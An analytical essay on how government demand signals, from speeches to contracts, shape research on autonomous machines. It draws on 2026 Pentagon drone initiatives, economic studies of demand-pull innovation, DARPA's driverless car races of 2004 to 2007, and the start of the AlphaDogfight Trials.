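# How government demand signals steer autonomy research

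## What a demand signal is and how it can change what gets researched

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task in a changing setting without step-by-step human control. A car that drives itself through traffic has it, and so does a drone that finds its way home after its operator loses the radio link. Firms and universities do much of the research behind such machines for their own reasons, but governments, and especially armed forces, also want the results and make many of their wishes public. People in the defence business use the term "demand signal" for any public act that shows what a government wants to buy or fund, from a speech to a signed order. The sums behind these signals can be very large. The US Department of Defense invests more in research and development than any other organisation in the world, and *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues,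 2024) puts its share of federal research spending at about 60 percent. It is harder to establish whether its announcements change what engineers work on or mostly describe what they were about to do anyway.

A Pentagon notice published on 21 August 2026 shows what a firm can and cannot learn from a demand signal. It announced a demonstration of unmanned ground vehicles at Camp Grafton in North Dakota that October. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials wanted complete vehicles able to do at least one of several jobs, including reconnaissance, carrying supplies, clearing explosives and evacuating casualties. They also wanted capabilities such as autonomous obstacle avoidance and all-terrain mobility. Only members of a drone consortium that the Pentagon had launched a few months earlier could enter, and firms whose vehicles did well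 might be invited to propose a prototype contract.

Suppose a company makes a tracked carrier that a soldier steers by remote control. Its managers can infer from the notice that obstacle-avoidance software now counts in their favour, that they need to join the consortium, and that soldiers will judge how easy the vehicle is to use. They cannot infer how many vehicles the Pentagon would buy or at what price, since Harper's account of the notice includes neither figure. The part of the Pentagon's online drone marketplace where military units would eventually order such robots was still under development. On this evidence, a cautious manager might assign two engineers to obstacle avoidance until October, but few would start a five-year research programme.

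### The commitment ladder

How much a firm should risk on a signal depends on how firmly the government has committed itself. Roughly from least to most binding, the signals are a statement, a solicitation, a budget request, an appropriation, a contract and delivery.

Officials can easily make a statement and easily drop it. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later the officials in charge set dates for it in a memo. They intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The dates make the plan firmer, but a new combatant command needs legislation. The officials noted in the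 memo that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

A solicitation is a published invitation to submit proposals or bids, with the criteria officials will use to judge them. The Camp Grafton notice is one example. A prize challenge is a variant in which the government pays for a demonstrated result and entrants cover their own costs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, used this approach in its driverless car races of 2004 to 2007.

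Newspapers often confuse requests with appropriations. An administration requests money, such as the $54.6 billion that followed the Replicator drone initiative, but only Congress can vote to appropriate it. Appropriations can come long after requests. Daniels (2026), in *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, found in mid-August that Congress had enacted none of the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted for defence in the fiscal year starting on 1 October. Lawmakers then extended the previous year's funding levels until mid-December, and Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that they had still not settled the amounts on 23 November. The kind of money also matters, for example to a firm whose product will take four years to finish. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* reports that senators moved nearly $69 billion requested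 as one-time spending into regular annual funding. In the longer *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that progress on drones, among other things, needs steady increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it.

Even a contract may commit the government to very little. In late September 2026 the Army and a Pentagon task force awarded ten companies counter-drone contracts that set a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion but left the quantity open. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026) reports that officials had obligated, or legally committed, $50 million, a little over 1 percent of the ceiling. The rest depended on a budget that Congress had not passed. The contract came before the appropriation in this case, so the order of the ladder is only a tendency.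 The headline figure for any signal should appear beside the amount the government has legally committed. The same applies to planned orders, such as the Pentagon's plan to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a September 2026 contest, which Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

Delivery is the last step, when a soldier has the machine. The Army's acquisition chief said the counter-drone marketplace could deliver products less than a month after they are ordered, but officials did not name the products they would order under the ten contracts or give delivery dates.

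### More research, different research, or the same research sooner

A signal that reaches a laboratory can have three effects, which discussions of defence technology often fail to distinguish. It can raise the *rate* of research, increasing total effort, as when the maker of the tracked carrier hires engineers it would not otherwise have hired. It can change the *direction* of research, as when the firm moves its existing engineers from a warehouse robot to a military one. Or it can change only the *timing*, so that the firm does in 2027 what it had planned for 2030.

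A demand signal can increase the total amount of research, redirect it, or make it happen sooner. These effects look alike from outside because in each case patents and prototypes for military ground robots multiply in the years after the signal. Telling them apart requires looking at total research budgets for an increase, at the projects firms gave up for a redirection, and at what happened some years later or in places where no government had asked for a change in timing. Timing is the easiest to overlook. A signal that brings a capability forward by three years matters a great deal to an army and to anyone forecasting the technology, but a record of what exists a decade later may not show it.

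A signal may also leave research unchanged. Brigadier General Matt Ross, the head of the counter-drone task force, said that a large contract would let companies raise capital "to build up their inventory". Larger stocks of an existing jammer are useful to a base commander, but they do not advance the capabilities frontier, which is the best performance anyone has demonstrated. Many signals aim instead to bring technology into regular use. Officials call a technology's move from research or prototype into regular military purchasing its *transition*, and a programme can succeed at transition without any new discoveries.

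### Push, pull and the single buyer

Governments have two broad ways to get the research they want. With technology push, they pay for it directly through grants, laboratories and development contracts. With demand pull, they promise to buy the result and leave firms to work out how to produce it.

The usual argument for push is that firms do less research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole, because rivals learn from their discoveries and they cannot keep the whole benefit. These gains to others are called spillovers. Nemet (2007), in a study of innovation and climate policy, collected estimates in which the private return to research averaged 25 percent and the public return 66 percent. The argument for pull is that customers know what they need, and a firm that expects a paying customer will choose research problems to meet those needs.

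In the 1960s two American agencies used case histories to argue over whether demand or basic research drives innovation. Pentagon analysts in Project HINDSIGHT studied 710 events in the development of satellites, aircraft, missiles and other military systems, and concluded that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 percent of them. They credited undirected science with 0.3 percent. The National Science Foundation sponsored a reply, TRACES, whose analysts studied 341 research events behind five technologies, including the video tape recorder and the oral contraceptive, and found that basic research dominated once they looked back thirty years. Nemet suspects that competition for federal budgets sharpened the language on both sides. The Pentagon's method also favoured its answer, because its analysts started from military technology that worked and so never counted needs that nobody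 had managed to meet. Economists have since mostly agreed that innovation needs both the push of science and the pull of demand at the same time.

In defence, one buyer dominates the market, a situation economists call monopsony. A maker of armed robots can sell only to its own government and, with that government's permission, a few allies, whereas a maker of warehouse robots that loses a customer can look for another. Howell and colleagues point out that the defence market is narrow, but that its buyer can tolerate considerable risk and, in the United States, has immense buying power when a project succeeds.

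The single buyer also writes the specification, so if the specification is wrong, the whole market's demand is for the wrong thing. In 2024 Doug Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, complained that all large-scale funding came through written requirements. He cited the saying attributed to Henry Ford that customers would have asked for faster horses.

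The buyer can also change its mind or change which office does the buying. In early July 2026, as Williams (2026) describes in *Under new management*, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the top of the department. Three months later, the Autonomous Warfare Command was announced, and Hegseth wants it to have its own buying powers. In October, a firm that had spent the summer getting to know one office had to find out which office would sign the orders.

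There is evidence that doubt of this kind reduces invention. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) studied wind power, where government policy had created a market worth billions of dollars. Filings of the most highly cited patents fell steeply as that market grew. He gives three reasons: the industry had settled on one turbine design, research funding and political attention had declined, and inventors whose ideas would take several years to pay off did not trust the policies to last. The last reason applies wherever a government is the source of demand, including for weapons.

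Firms do respond when the promise of demand is credible. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to US listed companies and found that government research contracts led companies to spend more on their own scientific research. They argue that companies are attracted by an unwritten promise that a firm that shows its ability at the research stage will get the production contract without competition. In a working-paper version, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, they add that the effect has weakened as the government has increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts. These findings concern how much research companies do, and they come from listed companies, which differ from the start-ups that now make many small drones.

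### A model of the firm's choice

The considerations so far fit into one line of arithmetic. For a firm deciding whether to take up a project,

*expected gain = P(technical success) × P(the government buys as announced) × margin × quantity + value in other markets − cost.*

The margin is what the firm earns on each unit above the cost of making it. The last term is the cost of research and development. The value in other markets is already an average over success and failure.

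Suppose a firm has money for only one project (the numbers here are invented). It could spend $25 million on research for a warehouse vehicle and expect $35 million in commercial profit before research costs, a net gain of $10 million. Or it could spend the same amount developing an autonomous supply vehicle for the army. Its engineers estimate a 50% chance of success, and its managers estimate a 20% chance that the army will buy the 5,000 vehicles it has discussed, each of which would earn the firm $20,000. The expected profit from army sales is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × $20,000 × 5,000, or $10 million. Sales to farms and mines add another $10 million. After research costs, the firm expects to lose $5 million on the army project, so it builds the warehouse vehicle. The table shows the effect of changing one term of the army project at a time.

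| What changes in the army project | Military sales ($m) | Other markets ($m) | Cost ($m) | Expected gain ($m) | The firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 25 | −5 | warehouse vehicle |
| Chance of technical success rises from 0.5 to 1 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 5 | warehouse vehicle |
| Chance that the army buys rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 15 | army vehicle |
| Margin rises from $20,000 to $60,000 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 15 | army vehicle |
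| Quantity rises from 5,000 to 20,000 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 | army vehicle |
| Value in other markets rises from $10m to $30m | 10 | 30 | 25 | 15 | army vehicle |
| A research award pays $20m of the cost | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | army vehicle |

Unlike the changes in the other rows, certain technical success would not change what the engineers build. They would still choose the warehouse vehicle, because the army's promise to buy is too weak to make solving its problem worthwhile. Moving up the commitment ladder raises the second probability, that the army will buy, while technology push mainly lowers cost.

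A change in one term can also come with a change in another. If the army raises its announced purchase from 5,000 vehicles to 20,000, but managers think the new figure is only a quarter as likely as the old one, the military part stays at $10 million. A demand for attritable machines, which are cheap enough that the user accepts losing them, usually lowers the margin and raises the quantity, and the firm has to guess which effect will be larger.

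A firm's chance of a sale also depends on whether the government buys from someone else. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, found that only 7.5 percent of firms received at least one contract in the most valuable quarter, and that private returns were tied to later production contracts only where large or vertically integrated firms won them without competition. A small newcomer's chance of a sale may therefore be low even when the government firmly intends to buy.

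The formula leaves out time and access to money. A start-up with eighteen months of cash cannot wait four years for an order, whatever the expected gain. Ross's remark about raising capital is relevant here because a contract with almost no money obligated can still persuade investors, whose money then pays for the research.

### The economists' dispute

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether demand governs invention. Jacob Schmookler, the leading advocate of the view that it does, argued that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible, and that inventors go where the profit is. A bigger market offers more profit and also exposes more people to problems worth solving. He counted patents for capital goods by the industry that would use them, in up to 23 industries, and found that investment in an industry accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in the number of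 patents aimed at it. When he grouped patents by the industry that produced them, the figure fell to about 43 percent. He took this to mean that scientific knowledge determines who makes an invention, while demand determines what it is for.

Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test on 443 large US corporations and 245 manufacturing industries and found the same link, but weaker. Investment explained about 54 percent of the variation in capital-goods patents, and purchases of materials explained about 15 percent of the variation in materials patents. Scherer expected invention to follow demand after a delay, but the two matched most closely in about the same year. This may be chance, or inventors may anticipate demand, in which case a public signal could affect invention before anyone spends money.

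In *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed the existing studies and attacked the whole line of work. They objected that the researchers used "demand" so loosely that almost any need qualified, worked backwards from successful innovations, left out basic research, and sometimes drew conclusions that their own results did not support. They accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but not that it is sufficient, and worried that governments that thought it was sufficient would cut research budgets. Other critics added that demand explains small improvements much better than breakthroughs, and Nemet later found the same pattern in wind power. The objection also applies to autonomy, since armies wanted vehicles that drove themselves long before anyone could build one.

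Daron Acemoglu's work on directed technical change put the demand side on firmer ground by asking which technologies firms improve, given that they can choose. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002) he distinguished a price effect, which draws inventors to techniques that make use of scarce and expensive inputs, from a market size effect, which draws them to techniques with many users. Procurement promises work mainly through the second. Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, built a model of it for medicines. Companies keep adding research on a type of drug until the last dollar spent just breaks even, and this gives

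*research spending = yearly profit from the market − (interest rate ÷ chance of discovery per dollar spent),*

or zero if the result is negative. If a discovery takes $200 million on average and the interest rate is 5 percent, nobody starts until the market yields $10 million a year. At $30 million a year companies spend $20 million on research, and at $60 million they spend $50 million. Below the threshold, a larger market buys no research at all, and the harder the science, the higher the threshold. The model thus has room for both Schmookler and his critics.

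"Market Size in Innovation" tested whether demand affects which drugs companies bring out. It used changes in market size that came from the ageing of the American population, because drug companies had not caused them. A 1 percent larger potential market for a type of drug led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs of that type. This is about the best evidence available that demand steers what an industry brings out. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because generic copies responded more than new medicines did and the effect on patents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

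### What a capability that follows a signal proves

Acemoglu and Linn used birth cohorts because good drugs create demand, so a researcher who sees drugs and demand rising together cannot tell which caused the other. The problem is worse in defence. Officials who write requirements attend demonstrations, talk to suppliers and read the same papers as the engineers, and a programme with impossible requirements embarrasses its sponsor. Governments therefore tend to ask for what already looks feasible, so a demand signal may not have caused a capability that appears after it.

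The Camp Grafton notice illustrates this. It came out eight weeks before the planned demonstration, so if a vehicle steered itself around obstacles there, its software came from earlier work. The officials probably asked for that ability because they had reason to think someone could supply it. Officials and suppliers may also both have been responding to Russia and Ukraine. Those countries had already used ground robots for many kinds of mission, and American officers and firms were watching.

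In military autonomy, wars, budgets and technical progress tend to arrive together, so there is no equivalent of population ageing as a separate source of demand. Some award programmes let researchers compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. For most other signals, the evidence consists of dates, sums of money and what firms were doing beforehand.

- What did the government specify? A named product, a performance threshold and an open invitation leave firms different amounts of room, and a vague request is easy to credit with whatever came next.
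- How binding was it? The answer is a rung on the ladder and two sums, the one announced and the one committed.
- What followed, and when? New research, a first demonstration, larger production and regular military use are separate results.
- What else could explain it? The main candidates are a commercial market, a foreign war, earlier public research, and work that the winning firm had under way before the signal.

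## DARPA's driverless car races, 2004 to 2007

The races grew out of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, in which Congress set a goal that one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015 but did not order any vehicles. Congress asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", as quoted in Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation*. Vehicles steered by soldiers over radio could have met that description, but DARPA's leaders took it as a reason to work on vehicles that drive themselves. In a ten-year review, DARPA (2014) described the longer-term aim as replacing people in dangerous work such as supply convoys.

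Congress had also allowed DARPA to pay cash prizes of up to $10 million a year. Any contest worth more than $1 million needed approval from a senior Pentagon official (DARPA, 2006). The first contest's prize was $1 million.

DARPA chose a prize because the usual grants had produced little. By 2002, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, over ten years of military-funded research had produced only a handful of slow, awkward prototypes. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) attributed this to the way the field worked. A few groups were tackling very hard terrain with very heavy computation, and they expected faster computers to eventually make their vehicles faster. DARPA wanted vehicles that could soon travel at 15 to 20 miles per hour over distances that matter to a convoy, and it wanted to attract people who had never worked on a Pentagon problem.

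In DARPA's first race, vehicles had to cross 142 miles of desert in under ten hours with nobody aboard or steering remotely, and the fastest to do so would win the whole prize. Teams could not spend federal money on their entries. Organisers gave them the route, a list of some 2,000 satellite-navigation points, only about three hours before the start. DARPA ran a second race on the same pattern and then a third on streets.

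| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles, desert | 132 miles, desert | 60 miles, streets with traffic |
| Prize money | $1m | $2m | $3.5m, over three places |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Winner | none | Stanford | Carnegie Mellon |

### Two races in the desert

No team won the prize money in the race on 13 March 2004. Two of the 15 finalists withdrew before the start, and several others never got clear of the starting area. A truck from Oshkosh mistook bushes for obstacles, repeatedly backed away from them and stopped for good at mile 1.2. Carnegie Mellon University's Humvee, Sandstorm, went furthest, but at mile 7.4 it took a hairpin too sharply and hung over the edge of a drop with its front wheels spinning and on fire.

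DARPA immediately announced a second race, and six weeks later a Pentagon official approved doubling the prize. On 8 October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course in Nevada, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Volkswagen, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. All but one of the 23 starters went farther than any vehicle had the year before.

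The jump from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months somewhat exaggerates the progress. In 2004 the hardest climb, up a ridge with cliff drops and tight switchbacks, began around mile 4, and Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004) quoted teams complaining that DARPA should have run the course in the opposite direction. In 2005 the course got harder gradually, and the worst pass came near the end. A vehicle with the same faults would have gone farther on the 2005 course, though no 2004 entrant could plausibly have finished either one.

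### What the rules rewarded

Teams could easily buy strong vehicles. DARPA judged that every vehicle that started the 2005 race was mechanically able to finish, and called the contest largely a "software race".

The organisers' list fixed the route, its width and a speed limit for each stretch, so in that respect the software had less to do than a human driver. It still had to work out where the vehicle was, since satellite positioning drifts and cuts out in tunnels, and distinguish rocks from shadows and dips. When it was unsure, it had to choose a speed fast enough to win without ending up in a ditch. Driving at the speed limits would have taken about six hours, and slowing down when unsure added less than an hour to Stanley's time.

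Carnegie Mellon's team, led by the robotics professor William "Red" Whittaker, tried to plan as much as possible before the start. It had stored maps of the whole region. On race morning in 2004, software plotted a path through the waypoints, which people in a trailer then corrected. There were 14 of these "route editors", according to Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge*. The first plan had a predicted time of 13 hours, three over the limit, so the team raised the speeds and cut the margins. The vehicle, Sandstorm, was weaker at perception. It had rolled over in a test ten days earlier, crushing about $250,000 of electronics, and its ability to avoid obstacles never fully recovered. In the race it hit fences and posts despite following an excellent plan. For 2005 the team entered a second vehicle and kept both the detailed planning and the long-range laser,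 which had a mount that steadied it over bumps.

Stanford put more of its effort into what the vehicle could learn on the way. Five laser scanners on Stanley's roof measured the ground ahead, and the computers combined those measurements with an estimate of the vehicle's position and tilt to map which patches were safe to drive on. Stanley used this map to set its direction and speed. Small errors in the tilt estimate can make flat ground look like a wall, so the programmers treated every measurement as uncertain and tuned the system on data from human driving. Because the lasers had a short range, Stanley used the ground they had just identified as safe to learn what drivable desert looked like to its longer-range camera, and could speed up when the distant view matched. The team had a rough version of the whole system running by December 2004, ten months before the race, and a separate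 group only tested it.

Stanford and Carnegie Mellon both had to build complete systems that worked for hours without help, whereas earlier research groups could publish on one component at a time. Stanford's 11-minute lead over seven hours does not show that learning beats mapping, especially as Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third.

In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, DARPA tested driverless vehicles in traffic with human-driven cars and one another. On a closed air base in Victorville, California, they had to merge, pass, park and take turns at junctions under the state's traffic rules. They could no longer treat everything around them as fixed. A car waiting at a junction had to track the others, predict what they would do and remember which arrived first. Carnegie Mellon's software used one planner for the route, another for lanes and right of way, and a third for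 the car's exact path. Its Chevrolet, Boss, won in just over four hours, and Stanford's entry took nineteen minutes longer. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) lists prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000, the last for Virginia Tech. There were also traffic jams among the robot cars and, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, the first collision between two robot cars.

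### How a small purse drew so much work

Some of the 2005 teams disclosed what they spent. Stanford's leader, Sebastian Thrun, told Tweney in *Eyes on the Prize* that his team's cost was about $500,000. PBS collected other teams' figures in *Meet the Teams*, *ENSCO*, *Indy Robot Racing Team*, *Blue Team* and *Red Team*.

| Team, 2005 | People | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | about 50 | $500,000 | 1st |
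| Carnegie Mellon (two vehicles) | over 100 | "Priceless" | 2nd and 3rd |
| Gray Team | 12 | $650,000 | 4th |
| ENSCO | 18 | $500,000 | out at 81 miles |
| Indy Robot Racing | 35 | $400,000 | did not qualify |
| Blue Team | 6 | $193,000 | did not qualify |

The five budgets with numbers add up to $2.24 million, more than the prize, and they leave out Carnegie Mellon, which had the largest team in the table. DARPA counted 43 semi-finalists. If the other 38 spent only $100,000 each, the total comes to about $6 million. The semi-finalists also had more than 1,000 members, and if each gave 200 unpaid hours worth $50 an hour, their labour adds another $10 million. These assumptions are guesses, but it is hard to get a total below $10 million.

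The prize money alone cannot explain this. A semi-finalist with an average chance of winning could expect $2 million ÷ 43, or about $47,000. Stanford needed a one-in-four chance for its expected winnings to cover its costs. In the firm's arithmetic set out earlier, the term for value elsewhere must have made up nearly all of the gain for most entrants. A partner in the venture firm that sponsored Stanford told Tweney that such gains included trained students, links with industry and contacts at DARPA. Suppliers gave equipment for the publicity. The Overbot team's *Initial budget estimates* listed zero for a software licence that the team was asking the maker to donate.

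*Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) describes the same pattern in other contests. Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, and some experts cited in the report recommend setting a purse at a quarter to a third of the expected cost. Sponsors paid for the DARPA race because it was unusual and famous, and Thrun doubted at the time that Stanford could have raised the money if the race had been the fifth such event. Prizes may therefore attract less sponsorship if they become routine.

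DARPA reported spending $7.8 million to run the 2005 race, on top of the $2 million prize. Tweney quotes a DARPA estimate of $22 million for the Grand Challenge, which may cover both desert races. Compared with the full public cost, the private effort appears to have been worth about one or two dollars per public dollar, not the eight or more suggested by the prize alone.

By 2007 DARPA had changed how it funded the races. Half of the $24 million that Kay gives for the Urban Challenge was seed money for 11 teams, up to $1 million each depending on performance. This was technology push with a race at the end. Kash (2007), in *R&D, DARPA style*, reports that a defence spending bill forced DARPA to withdraw the cash prizes in 2006, before officials found a way to restore them. The withdrawal moved a seemingly firm promise down the commitment ladder while teams were already building.

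The races appear to have both prompted new research and redirected existing work. Of the 195 applicants in 2005, 160 were new. The Gray Team, from a Louisiana insurance company, did research that would not otherwise have happened. Its lead programmer had known nothing about robotics a year earlier, according to PBS's *A Triumph for New Orleans*. The team finished in seven and a half hours, although most of its members had lost their homes to hurricanes. The effect on university laboratories was more a change of direction. Thomas Strat, the contest's deputy director, told AFCEA that many of them had plenty of talent but no focus, and that "we've given them a purpose".

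The top three teams, however, came out of one research tradition, which the government had been funding. Watzman wrote for Carnegie Mellon that Thrun had been a professor there and that Mike Montemerlo, who led the Stanford team with him, had earned a doctorate there under Whittaker. DARPA had funded Thrun's work for more than eight years. The ban on federal funds applied to the race entry, but entrants could still use what they had already learned.

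### From the finish line to Google

In 2009 Google started a project to build a driverless car and recruited people from the races. Thrun led the project, and Montemerlo joined it along with Chris Urmson, Carnegie Mellon's technical director, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in 2004. In 2016 the project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Race participants also founded rival companies. Urmson co-founded Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, and Jesse Levinson of the Stanford team co-founded the robotaxi firm Zoox.

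Levandowski's motorcycle never finished a race, but Google still hired him. This suggests that employers valued the races more for bringing together people who had tried to build driverless vehicles than for ranking the vehicles. The races also changed what investors and executives believed. After the 2007 race, Whittaker told Electronic Design that "once the perception of what's possible changes, it never goes back".

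Team DAD, entered by two brothers, brought a rotating device with 64 laser sensors to the 2005 race that scanned all the way around the vehicle. One of the brothers, David Hall, sold it through a company called Velodyne, and five of the six Urban Challenge finishers used it. Hall built the sensor for the race, so it is about the clearest example in this case of an invention that DARPA's races caused. According to R&D World, the sensor cost $75,000 in 2007, and the price of laser scanners for cars has since fallen to the low hundreds of dollars. That fall owes more to car makers' orders than to DARPA.

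The driverless ride business now extends well beyond the people who raced. By mid-2025 the Chinese company Baidu had given more than 11 million rides, 1.4 million of them in the first quarter, and Tesla had opened a small pilot in Austin. Baidu took no part in the races, though DARPA had published every 2005 team's technical paper. It still took thirteen years after Boss's victory for Waymo to open a service without safety drivers to the general public, in Phoenix in 2020.

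### What the Army got

The soldiers for whom Congress set the goal received much less. Oshkosh moved technology from its 2005 entry onto an Army supply truck and demonstrated it in Arizona in January 2006. DARPA's 2014 review named two efforts, both for the Marine Corps: an unmanned vehicle from Oshkosh, and work on smaller vehicles by TORC Robotics, which had finished the Urban Challenge. Neither had produced a fleet. In 2009 the Pentagon had cancelled Future Combat Systems, the Army programme that DARPA expected to use race technology. In 2015 the armed forces were nowhere near the one-third goal. The truck maker Daimler bought a majority of TORC in 2019 to develop self-driving freight lorries.

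Nearly nineteen years after Boss crossed the finish line, the officials behind the Camp Grafton notice were still asking for obstacle avoidance and vehicles to carry supplies.

Part of the reason is technical. City streets have maps, painted lanes and rules for most situations, and a robotaxi that meets something strange can stop. An off-road convoy in a war has none of these aids, and stopping may be its worst choice. DARPA acknowledged in 2006 that building a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments remained a challenge. The military also placed no large order after the races. Google could offer engineers years of steady funding and the prospect of a very large civilian market, while the government's demand signal never went beyond a prize. That signal steered research on the technology but largely failed to bring it into military use.

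### Whether it would have happened anyway

In its 2004 report, DARPA doubted that the field would have progressed much without either the race or a substantial new investment. DARPA sponsored the race, and some of the field's history is evidence against its judgement.

DARPA had tried to develop a driverless vehicle once before. From 1983 it funded the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine built by the defence contractor Martin Marietta near Denver. In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at some 3 kilometres an hour. Within two years it was going several times faster, but DARPA ended the programme late in the decade. The military had requested and funded this capability twenty years too early. The knowledge survived, much of it at Carnegie Mellon, which had worked on the programme and kept building self-driving vans. In 1995 one of the university's cars steered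 itself for about 98 percent of a drive across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals.

By 1987, Ernst Dickmanns of the German armed forces' university in Munich had a van driving itself at 96 kilometres an hour on an empty motorway. In 1995 his team sent a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark and back. It drove itself for about 95 percent of the way, at up to 175 kilometres an hour, using cameras to find the lanes and overtaking slower cars. A large European research programme backed by car makers supported the work without holding a race.

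The 2005 winner was no faster than these earlier cars, but they had a person ready to take over and drove on good roads with painted lines. Before the races, nobody had shown a vehicle that could drive 132 miles over rough ground with no one to step in. Laser scanners, accurate satellite positioning and cheap computers were all available by 2004, and the research groups that DARPA found too patient were probably right that speed would come. The races therefore most likely brought forward, by some years, a capability that was already on its way. They also gathered the people working on it in one place when a rich company was ready to hire them.

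DARPA later ran another prize contest, the Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015, in which teams sent robots into a mock disaster site to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs. DARPA funded many of the teams directly and made the final harder after strong results in the 2013 trials. A South Korean team won the $2 million first prize in 2015. Google bought the winner of the trials, the Japanese firm Schaft, in 2013 and closed it in 2018. Disaster robots had hardly any buyers, and no industry comparable to robotaxis appeared. Some of the talent found a use later, when investors hoped for a civilian market and thought humanoid robots might work in factories. Jerry Pratt, who led the second-placed team, became chief technology officer of the humanoid-robot company Figure in 2022. The contrast with the driverless car races suggests that a prize succeeds when the technology has a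 large potential market, which DARPA did not create.

DARPA conceded in 2014 that the effects of the car races are not easy to quantify. Kay reports estimates that the $10 million X Prize drew $100 million of research and that a $2 million prize for rocket-powered landers drew $20 million, but gives no estimate for DARPA's races. Such figures count everything entrants spent, including any money they would have spent on something similar without a prize.

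*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, came closer to an answer by studying a much older case. The Royal Agricultural Society of England gave prizes for farm machinery from 1839 to 1939. For part of that time it rotated the categories on a fixed schedule, so the choice of subject did not depend on which technology was already advancing. The prizes drew more entrants and raised the quality of patents at the time. The paper concluded that inventors had not just switched from other work, and that medals mattered more than cash, which fits what Thrun said about fundraising. DARPA chose its subject because Congress had asked for it and the parts were nearly ready. All three of its races had the same theme, so there is no year with a different subject to compare them with.

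## AI pilots, from a DARPA programme to the Air Force's drone wingmen

The Army never placed a large order for the vehicles that came out of DARPA's races, but the Air Force has gone further with aircraft that fly themselves. In May 2019 DARPA invited researchers to teach software to dogfight. In June 2026 the Air Force signed production contracts for two uncrewed fighters and opened a contest for the software that will fly them. Each step has a public date, so the connection between research and purchasing is easier to trace here than in most cases.

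DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began with the problem of trust. Autopilots and the systems that keep an aircraft from hitting the ground follow fixed rules, so engineers can predict what they will do. Engineers have no such assurance about software that has learned by trial and error. In DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), officials described future pilots as commanders who direct a group of cheap uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit, which they can do only if they trust the aircraft to perform. DARPA expected dogfights, or close-range combat between fighter aircraft, to be rare in future wars, but it chose them for the programme because new pilots prove themselves that way and because a dogfight has a clear objective and a measurable result.

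### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before the main ACE programme began, DARPA ran a contest, with no prize money, to find people who could write the software. It picked eight teams, including Lockheed Martin, Boeing's subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees. The smallest entrant had four people. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes them from the organisers' side.

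Every team flew the same simulated F-16 and could practise against programs that the laboratory supplied. These ranged from the simplest, "Zombie", which flew straight and level, to the best, which had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. After two events and an online scrimmage, the teams met for a three-day final in August 2020. They faced the laboratory's programs on the first day and one another on the second. On the third, the top four played a knockout and the winner fought a human pilot.

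The leading teams used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Simulated fights run faster than real time, so a program can practise far more than any pilot. But an untrained program flying at random almost never gets an opponent in its sights, so it almost never earns a reward to learn from. Lockheed's team added smaller rewards for useful steps along the way, as Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The team trained three programs for different situations and a fourth that switched between them. Heron's engineers let their program adjust the controls about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to use fifty. One of the engineers said in a live question-and-answer session that this made its flying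 smoother and its aim steadier (Aviation Today, 2020).

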